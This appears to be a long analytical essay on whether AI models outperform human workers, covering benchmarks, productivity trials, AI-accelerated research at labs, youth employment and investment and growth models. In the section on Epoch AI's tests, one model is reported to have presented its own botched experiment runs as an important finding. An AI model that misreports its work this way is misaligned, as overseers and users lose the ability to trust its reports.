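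The horizon shrinks quickly when an employer wants more reliability. In METR's early results, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. The last figure is only a rough extrapolation, since it lies at the far end of a fitted curve, but it explains how a model can complete a day's programming and still need supervision on routine work.

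When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In March 2026 METR's researchers held an exercise in which they imagined already having agents with horizons of around 200 hours, or five working weeks (METR *Notes*, "We spent 2 hours working in the future").

Freelance projects don't follow METR's curve. When the Center for AI Safety grouped its 240 projects by how long the freelancer had taken, the models did no worse on the longer ones, and if anything slightly better. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. Human working time is a good measure of difficulty in programming, but a poor one across different kinds of projects. A long time horizon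 in software therefore doesn't imply that a model can do equally long work in architecture or video.

The tests that decide success or failure can also be too lenient. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, uses automated tests to grade changes to software. METR reported in March 2026 that maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, would reject roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed these tests. If maintainers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, the agent could never reach 80% reliability by their standard, even on the shortest tasks. METR concludes only that benchmark scores can exaggerate how useful agents are without better prompting or human feedback. An employee's first attempt at a change often needs revision too.

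The time horizon also leaves out how much the agent may spend. This matters more as developers run many agents at once. An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents day and night for eight days. The system starts up on a laptop and has its own core, disk and network drivers, windows, an installer and a login screen. If 1,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have worked a total of 192,000 hours.

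This is strong evidence that a model can sustain a very large project. It doesn't give a success rate, because an engineer at the company chose the task and reported one result. It also doesn't give a cost to compare with that of a team of programmers.

### What the same money buys from people and agents

METR has proposed a second measure, the expenditure horizon, which takes cost into account. It is the budget at which an agent and human workers achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure applies to problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster, and includes the cost of labour, running the agent and computing for experiments.

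METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. By March 2026, contestants had cut the training time to about 86 seconds. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement, less than one second, takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then ran six long attempts with AI agents. The apparent improvements from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from selecting lucky runs, and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Across the six attempts, METR estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. At the human rate, spending $3,000 produces an improvement of about 1.2%.

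According to METR, an agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget may still gain little from being run again and again. METR compares this to apple-picking. Agents quickly and cheaply pick the apples they can reach, which leaves none for a second agent, but a person with a ladder can go on picking. On this account, giving the agents more money would do little to extend the horizon, but a more capable model would extend it.

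These numbers are rough. The estimate of human cost depends on a few people's memories, and METR's set-up was probably wasteful, with experiments making up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR argues that cheaper experiments would not have changed the horizon dramatically. The measure also leaves out people working with agents, who may do better than either alone. Some later models may have no expenditure horizon at all, because the two curves cross only if agents stop finding improvements sooner than people do. An agent that keeps finding them for as long as people do would be the better buy at any budget.

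### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which brings the comparison closer to a real job. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, from graphic design to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools. Graders listed what they would expect of an employee on each task and scored the model by the share of those expectations its work met. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to the model.

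Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is a failing score. Epoch would have rejected such work from a person or sent it back. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met mainly the easier requirements.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The models generally did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a pattern from examples.

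Epoch repeated the test in November with six newer models, and again none met its employee standard on any task. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models lead Epoch's general capabilities index with nearly equal scores, so the index did not reflect this difference. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

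A model can score 82% without finishing any task because finishing a task means meeting all its requirements. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each independently 82% of the time. It will meet all 20 in only 2% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would succeed in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a model can improve for years without completing a task and then complete many within a short time.

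Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that models met the standard on no task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks. Because the test has so few tasks, all from one research organisation, its results are a better guide to how models fail than to how often they would fail elsewhere.

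A larger test shows the same gap between partial and complete success. AA-Briefcase contains 91 tasks from projects that would take several weeks, with the information scattered over thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it, the leading model, Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weak models overlooked files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. These subtler errors are more dangerous to an employer because the work looks finished. On a later version of the test, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the requirements, but Anthropic's table does not show how many tasks it completed in full.

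No model leads on every test. Fable 5.2 is far ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks, but OpenAI reports that Astra beats Fable by 5.5 points on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI also reports that Astra's pass rate on a test of legal assignments was more than twice Fable's, for about a sixth of the cost. An employer would therefore have to test models on each kind of work before choosing one for it.

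### Physical work

Waymo, which Jones used as a comparison in his budget argument, runs driverless taxis that do paid work in the physical world. But engineers build and train a driving system for one job rather than scaling up a GPT, so even a flawless safety record would not show that a much larger language model can outperform people at a wide range of work.

Robots controlled by a general model are more relevant. RoboDojo tests how well an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot using camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 also beat most systems designed specifically for robots, according to Anthropic's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic ran this test itself and doesn't give a human score.

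The company has also shown Fable 5.2 controlling real robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture, and says the model has improved even at robotics tasks it was not explicitly trained on. These short demonstrations are far less demanding than a shift on a building site or a hospital ward, but they weaken the assumption that such a model can only handle text. If the same general model keeps improving at both office work and robot control, the "wide range" in Jones's question will eventually have to include some manual work.

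## Effects on output and employment where models are used

A model that does well on set tasks may still add little in a workplace, where people already know the job and have to fit the model's output into the rest of their work. The best measurements of workplace effects come from software. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers about a fifth slower. By October 2026, Anthropic, whose staff rely heavily on its own models, was improving those models about twice as fast as before. In the wider labour market, the main change that may be due to AI is that employers hire fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to it.

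### Randomised trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Because the tasks were defined beforehand, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it can in studies that count output.

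The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

after adjusting for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Jones expected investment to follow visible superiority, but these users saw a benefit that did not exist, so enthusiastic customers are weak evidence that a model has passed the threshold.

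Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent additional time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The tools, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, also lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors build up over years.

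This was a hard test for AI, because the developers were experts working on code they already knew. Becker and colleagues stress that AI could still save a lot of time on new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite experiments in which programmers finished set exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI. They also cite studies that found substantial gains outside software. In most of this research, less experienced workers gain the most.

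METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI.

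Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 70% on another 40 of the same length, for an average saving of 34%. If developers keep those 40 tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

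A speedup can also overstate the value gained. A programmer who uses AI to build a week-long project in an hour has worked 40 times as fast, but gains little if the result was barely worth an hour of work. A later survey by METR (2026) asked AI users about speed and value separately, though METR warns that people find such quantitative questions hard to answer accurately.

### AI companies as users of their own models

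AI companies face fewer obstacles to adopting models than almost any other employer. Their staff understand the models, can use them before release and do not need a licence to do the work. If models were already better than people at AI research and other employers were just slow to adopt them, output and employment should change at AI companies first.

Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* reports Anthropic's internal figures. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its production systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated producing four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the true gain.

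Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research eight times the code might represent. He used a standard economic formula in which output depends on two kinds of work:

Y = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and the other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or 2.83. The formula assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who had AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for comparable tasks. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code after adjusting for this is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives roughly a doubling of research output. His own central estimate is 2.5, which others at METR dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a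 guess that AI had sped up staff's work only about 1.55-fold.

When researchers become more productive, model development speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is proportional to researchers' productivity to the power of 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain per researcher then makes research 1.77 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a more conservative estimate, in which engineers working 1.6 times as fast make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and some progress comes from buying more chips and data.

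The best direct measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to passages that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

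Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes, with great uncertainty, about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that estimate is right, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would mean researchers were about 2.9 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's figures.

Staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that users of the strongest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. By the same rule, research would be nearly four times as fast, which is above METR's range. METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

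| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person, mid-2026 | 8 | Length and usefulness of the code |
| Staff's own estimates, October 2026 | 12 | Any check against measured output |
| Output per researcher, Kwa's estimate | 2.5 | AI's help with work other than coding |
| Growth of the capabilities index | 1.9 | Work that is hard to specify or check |

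METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to state exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

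By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

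The two companies' findings can both be right. The share of code that AI writes measures typing, and it can rise from zero to 90% without speeding up research if typing never held research back. The indices, which measure results, also come from different companies with different models. An earlier guess in *My picture of the present in AI* was that DeepMind gained much less from AI than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and at working as agents.

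DeepMind's account had changed by late November, when its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the company was releasing and improving Gemini models faster because AI was helping to develop its successors, as Mint reports in *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no measurement, so the October figures remain the better evidence for the period they cover.

Even at Anthropic, people still direct the work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much worse at choosing goals. People chose the AI safety problem for one project in which, Business Standard reports, two researchers given about a week made modest progress and Claude agents working for a total of 800 hours came close to a solution. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting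 them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow millions of US workers through June 2026 using records from the payroll company ADP. They find no sign of widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. According to the Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed 40% of jobs and rose by 10% in the rest, which together produce the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Just over half of the gap therefore comes from the fall in the most exposed jobs, and the remainder from growth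 in the other jobs.

Employers mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay did not adjust. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to support their own work.

Rising interest rates are one alternative explanation for the gap, since they made many companies cut hiring. But InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) notes that the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations. The end of a pandemic hiring boom doesn't fully explain it either, because by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others.

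However, the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but that total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which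 suggests that at least part of the decline has another cause.

If AI is responsible for much of the US gap, it plausibly affects beginners first because they typically receive well-specified tasks, rely on knowledge from textbooks and manuals, and have a senior colleague check their work. Having to check a model's work removes much of its advantage over an experienced professional, but employers already have to check a junior's work. A model can therefore replace some beginners long before it outperforms their supervisors.

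### What the labour market would look like past the threshold

If models had passed the threshold and employers had adopted them, experienced workers would also be losing work, in many dissimilar occupations. Pay would tend to fall too, because few clients would pay a freelancer $633 for a project that a model could reliably do for $150. Companies with very few employees would take business from larger rivals. None of this appears in the Stanford data, which show stable pay and no comparable gap for experienced workers.

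Those data end in June 2026, months before Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score on the Remote Labor Index to 41%, so they can't show that model's effect.

National productivity statistics are a less sensitive measure. The occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. Suppose every employer in them used a model as good as GPT-5 and cut the cost of the work by 15%, as OpenAI's estimate implies when checking is included. The saving would be about $450 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. Spread over five years, it would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. A model that did all of this work at negligible cost would free up 10% of GDP, or about two percentage points a year over the same period. National figures can therefore help to rule out a superior model in general use, but they would barely show the effect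 of a useful assistant. This partly explains Hanania's puzzle of rapid progress in AI with little visible growth.

### How superiority could stay hidden

Employers may need years to learn to use a new technology well. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their plants around them. A company that adopts a superior model similarly has to give it access to records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and rearrange jobs designed for people. Using AI at all is a much smaller step. The 2025 version of the Stanford paper (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen) cites a survey in which 46% of US adults used language models at work by the middle of that year, but many of them may have used the models only for small tasks such as drafting emails.

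Complementary tasks limit the gain even for a company that adopts quickly. If a model takes over a share s of a job and does it g times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

If a lawyer spends half the week on research and drafting and the other half with clients and in court, a model that does the research and drafting instantly can at most double the lawyer's output. The model would be far better at drafting, but the firm would still need lawyers to meet clients and appear in court.

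Regulation can preserve jobs even when a model makes fewer mistakes than the people who hold them. Where the law requires a licensed professional to sign a prescription or an audit, the employer still has to keep one.

Rising demand can also hide the effect. Suppose AI makes each worker g times as productive, labour is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If a 1% price cut raises sales by about ε%, employment changes by a factor of

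g^(ε − 1)

When productivity doubles and ε is 1, employment stays the same. If ε is 1.5, employment rises by 41%, and if ε is 0.5, it falls by 29%. Stable employment therefore doesn't show that a model is useless. But this relationship holds only while each extra sale needs some human work. Once a model can do the whole job more cheaply than a person, rising demand no longer protects those workers because the model can do the extra work too.

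### Telling slow adoption from insufficient ability

Total employment looks much the same whether models are not yet superior or are superior but little used. Other observations would distinguish the two.

| Observation | Models not yet superior | Models superior but not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A person corrects the model's work | The work improves | It improves little or gets worse |
| Employers with few barriers to adoption | They keep people on the work | They do it with hardly any people |
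| A better model comes out | Existing users' output jumps | Most gains come from new users and reorganised work, even between releases |
| A government lifts a licensing rule | Employers change little | Employers soon replace people |

The evidence from AI companies mostly fits the middle column. Anthropic has a strong incentive to hand research over to Claude, but people there still choose the goals. Its code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times by mid-year, as stronger models became available, which suggests that the models' ability had been the main limit. DeepMind's 88% also fits but is weaker evidence, because a company may insist on human involvement out of caution even where it adds nothing.

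Research is harder to delegate to a model than much office work, so models could outperform people in other occupations first. Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own tasks covers some more ordinary work, and slow adoption can't explain the models' failures there, because Epoch was willing to delegate the tasks. A stronger test would compare a model working alone with professionals in many occupations doing the same assignments alone, with the model's help, and as reviewers of its work. If the model did best alone, the remaining obstacle would be adoption.

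Freelance marketplaces offer a simpler check because clients buy one project at a time, so they have no staff to dismiss and little to reorganise. If models eventually complete nearly all these projects acceptably at a lower price, and clients still pay people as much as before, slow adoption will be the more likely explanation. With models succeeding at 41% of projects, clients still have a good reason to hire a person.

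## How much investment a superior model would justify

A model can earn back an enormous investment long before it can do whole jobs. If it takes over even a small part of the world's paid work, customers will pay for it out of the wages they save. Investors can use those savings to estimate how much is worth spending on chips and data centres.

### From wages to capital

The calculation is

K = W × a × k / (r + δ)

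where K is the capital that investors can justify, W the world's yearly labour income, a the share of paid work that models do, and k the share of those wages that developers keep after giving customers a discount and paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. W × a × k is therefore what the capital earns in a year. The return investors require is r, and δ is depreciation, the fraction of its value that the equipment loses each year. Every dollar of capital has to earn enough to cover both. Economists apply this rule to any machine, and Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, apply it to AI companies.

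*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the world's labour income at about $50 trillion a year. If models did 10% of that work and developers kept 20% of the wages, developers would earn $1 trillion a year. With a required return of 10% and depreciation of 25%, each dollar of capital must earn 35 cents a year, so $1 trillion would justify about $2.9 trillion of capital. The inputs are illustrative, and the table varies them one at a time.

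| Change from the example | Justified capital |
|---|---|
| None | $2.9 trillion |
| Labour income of $60 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Models do 1% of the work | $0.29 trillion |
| Models do 30% of the work | $8.6 trillion |
| Developers keep 5% of the wages | $0.7 trillion |
| Developers keep 50% of the wages | $7.1 trillion |
| Required return of 20% | $2.2 trillion |
| Depreciation of 15% | $4.0 trillion |
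| Depreciation of 50% | $1.7 trillion |

Financing terms have the least effect on how much investment is justified. Doubling the required return lowers the total by less than a quarter, while doubling either the share of work or the share of wages kept doubles it. Investors know little about either share, and the share of wages kept could shrink if competing models become similar.

K is a stock of equipment, so it is not directly comparable with a year's spending. Maintaining $2.9 trillion of capital that loses a quarter of its value each year costs about $0.7 trillion a year, close to what the five largest US builders of data centres were forecast to spend in 2026.

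A model doesn't have to meet the threshold to justify investment on this scale. Developers would need to earn $350 billion a year to justify a trillion dollars of capital. If they keep a fifth of the value their models create, that value must equal 3.5% of the world's wages. Cotra thought that models trained only on short tasks could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of valuable labour, which would justify about $1.4 trillion. Even an assistant that needs constant checking could justify a large investment. In the earlier example, a model like GPT-5 saved US employers $450 billion a year, and a fifth of that saving would support about $260 billion of capital from the US alone.

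Investors don't need to be confident either. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that models will do half of all work, and that otherwise models will do none, the expected share is 10%. Investors who are indifferent to risk would then commit the same $2.9 trillion.

Jones's prediction that the largest models would absorb a substantial share of world GDP is much more demanding. If models did all the world's paid work and developers kept 20% of the wages, the formula would justify $29 trillion of capital. Replacing a quarter of it each year would cost about 7% of today's world output. AI could absorb much more than that for long only if developers kept a larger share or output grew. A single trillion-dollar model, the upper end of Jones's range, is also hard to justify if newer models make it obsolete within a year. It would have to earn $1.1 trillion in that year. If its developer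 kept 20% of the wages, the model would have to do 11% of the world's paid work by itself.

Chips also lose value before they have customers. At the same rates, a chip bought three years before it has any paying work is worth about a third as much as one used from the start.

### The GATE model

The formula holds wages and output fixed, but automation on this scale would raise output, and some of the extra output would pay for more automation. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a three-part model of the world economy that includes this loop. In the first part, spending on chips and research increases effective compute. In the second, more training compute lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and more inference provides more "digital workers" to do them. In the third, these workers combine with people, machinery and natural resources to produce output, which pays for consumption and further investment.

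A single imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions to maximize consumption over time. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), explains that this avoids arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete.

Potlogea and Ho report that, on the default settings, the optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, about 65 times what the five largest US builders spent that year. The planner invests so much because it counts every benefit to society, not only what developers can charge for, and is assumed to be certain that enough compute will eventually automate every task. These assumptions amount to setting both a and k to 100% in the simple formula, which justifies $143 trillion of capital. The planner starts building well before the models earn much because each year of delay postpones an enormous gain.

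In Potlogea and Ho's model, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three restraints: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and people who lose work to AI cannot move to other tasks. The first restraint barely changed modelled investment in 2025. Adding the second reduced it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three, output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

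In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call this extremely unlikely, and the economics podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singles it out for ridicule. GATE leaves out the time companies need to adopt a technology, the robots that manual work requires and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out technical progress outside AI, which would speed up growth.

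Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't fully explain the gap between the planner's investment and that of real investors. But a 65-fold gap is at least as good a reason to doubt the model. Real investors don't know that full automation is possible, and they receive only the part of the benefit that customers pay for. GATE more convincingly supports the narrower claim that investors' spending can depend far more on what they expect models to do eventually than on what models can do now.

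### Explosive growth and the work that holds it back

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments over whether AI could raise economic growth about tenfold, to more than 30% a year. They note that nobody can manufacture more people, but that if AI can replace human labour, companies can buy more labour with their profits, as they now buy machines.

One argument concerns research. Doubling both workers and machines should roughly double output, and the additional workers also produce new ideas that make everyone more productive. Output therefore more than doubles, which pays for a still larger increase in the next round. New ideas become harder to find, which weakens the effect. In their model, growth nevertheless keeps accelerating if

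λ/φ + β > 1

where β measures how output responds to more labour and capital, and λ/φ measures how productivity responds to more research. Estimates for the US economy put λ/φ at about 0.32, so β needs to be only 0.68. Full doubling of output corresponds to a β of 1.

Another argument works without any new ideas and depends on the price of a digital worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost per digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

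where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Matching this would cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of 2023, and a savings rate of 20% would be enough. If the brain performs 10^16, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. A tenfold uncertainty about the brain can therefore decide the result, although cheaper chips would reduce the cost in either case.

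The main objection is that some work resists automation and holds back the rest of the economy, which economists call a Baumol effect. As automated work becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements to it matter less. Erdil and Besiroglu cite the economist Philippe Aghion and two co-authors, who showed in 2018 that an economy could automate nearly everything and still grow at a limited rate.

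To measure the effect, Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that a share f of tasks still needs people, that AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, and that all workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ, a negative number, describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. The further ρ is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −0.65, GATE's default | ρ = −2 | No substitution at all |
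|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 345 | 32 | 10 |

The share of tasks that AI automates matters more than the strength of the bottleneck. If AI automates a tenth of tasks, output rises by 11% to 31% in total, which is barely noticeable when spread over 20 years. But in the earlier example, a tenth of the world's work was enough to justify $2.9 trillion of capital, so very large investments are compatible with ordinary growth.

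The figures at the other end of the table depend heavily on the assumptions. If displaced workers can't move to other tasks, automating 90% with a ρ of −2 raises output only 3.2-fold instead of 32-fold. Computing hardware also limits the supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the hardware in the world in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also take their plausible values for ρ from studies of how well machines replace labour, but tasks may be much poorer substitutes for one another. Even a hundredfold rise in output produces growth of 30% a year only if it happens within about 18 years.

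Much of the disagreement among economists is therefore about how much work AI will take over, and how soon. Daron Acemoglu, whom Potlogea and Ho cite as a leading sceptic, expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years. An assistant as good as GPT-5 would add about that much if every employer in GDPval's occupations used it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can do nearly everything, and think explosive growth by the end of the century is about as likely as not. Each forecast could be right for the kind of AI it covers.

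### Slow takeoff and research feedback

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so the takeoff is slow only in comparison with a sudden jump. At GATE's 20%, output would double in slightly under four years. A slow takeoff gives ordinary investors more warning than a sudden one, and time to respond, because models generate large and growing revenues for years before the most dramatic changes.

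Jones expected this path if the thousandfold model could design better algorithms and hardware. The question is whether each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring about the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three numbers:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

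They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of 9% per point, so doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times gives 6% per point. Even these figures overstate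 AI's effect on research, because researchers' labour is only one of the inputs.

Feedback this weak can't sustain itself, but at 9% per point, the same equations imply that it eventually raises the pace of algorithmic progress to about 2.3 times what it would be without AI's help. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is therefore not evidence of a runaway process. The gain per point also seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

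Several limits could weaken the loop as it speeds up. Better ideas may be of little use without more chips to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies to try to measure how well researchers' labour can replace computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In a METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

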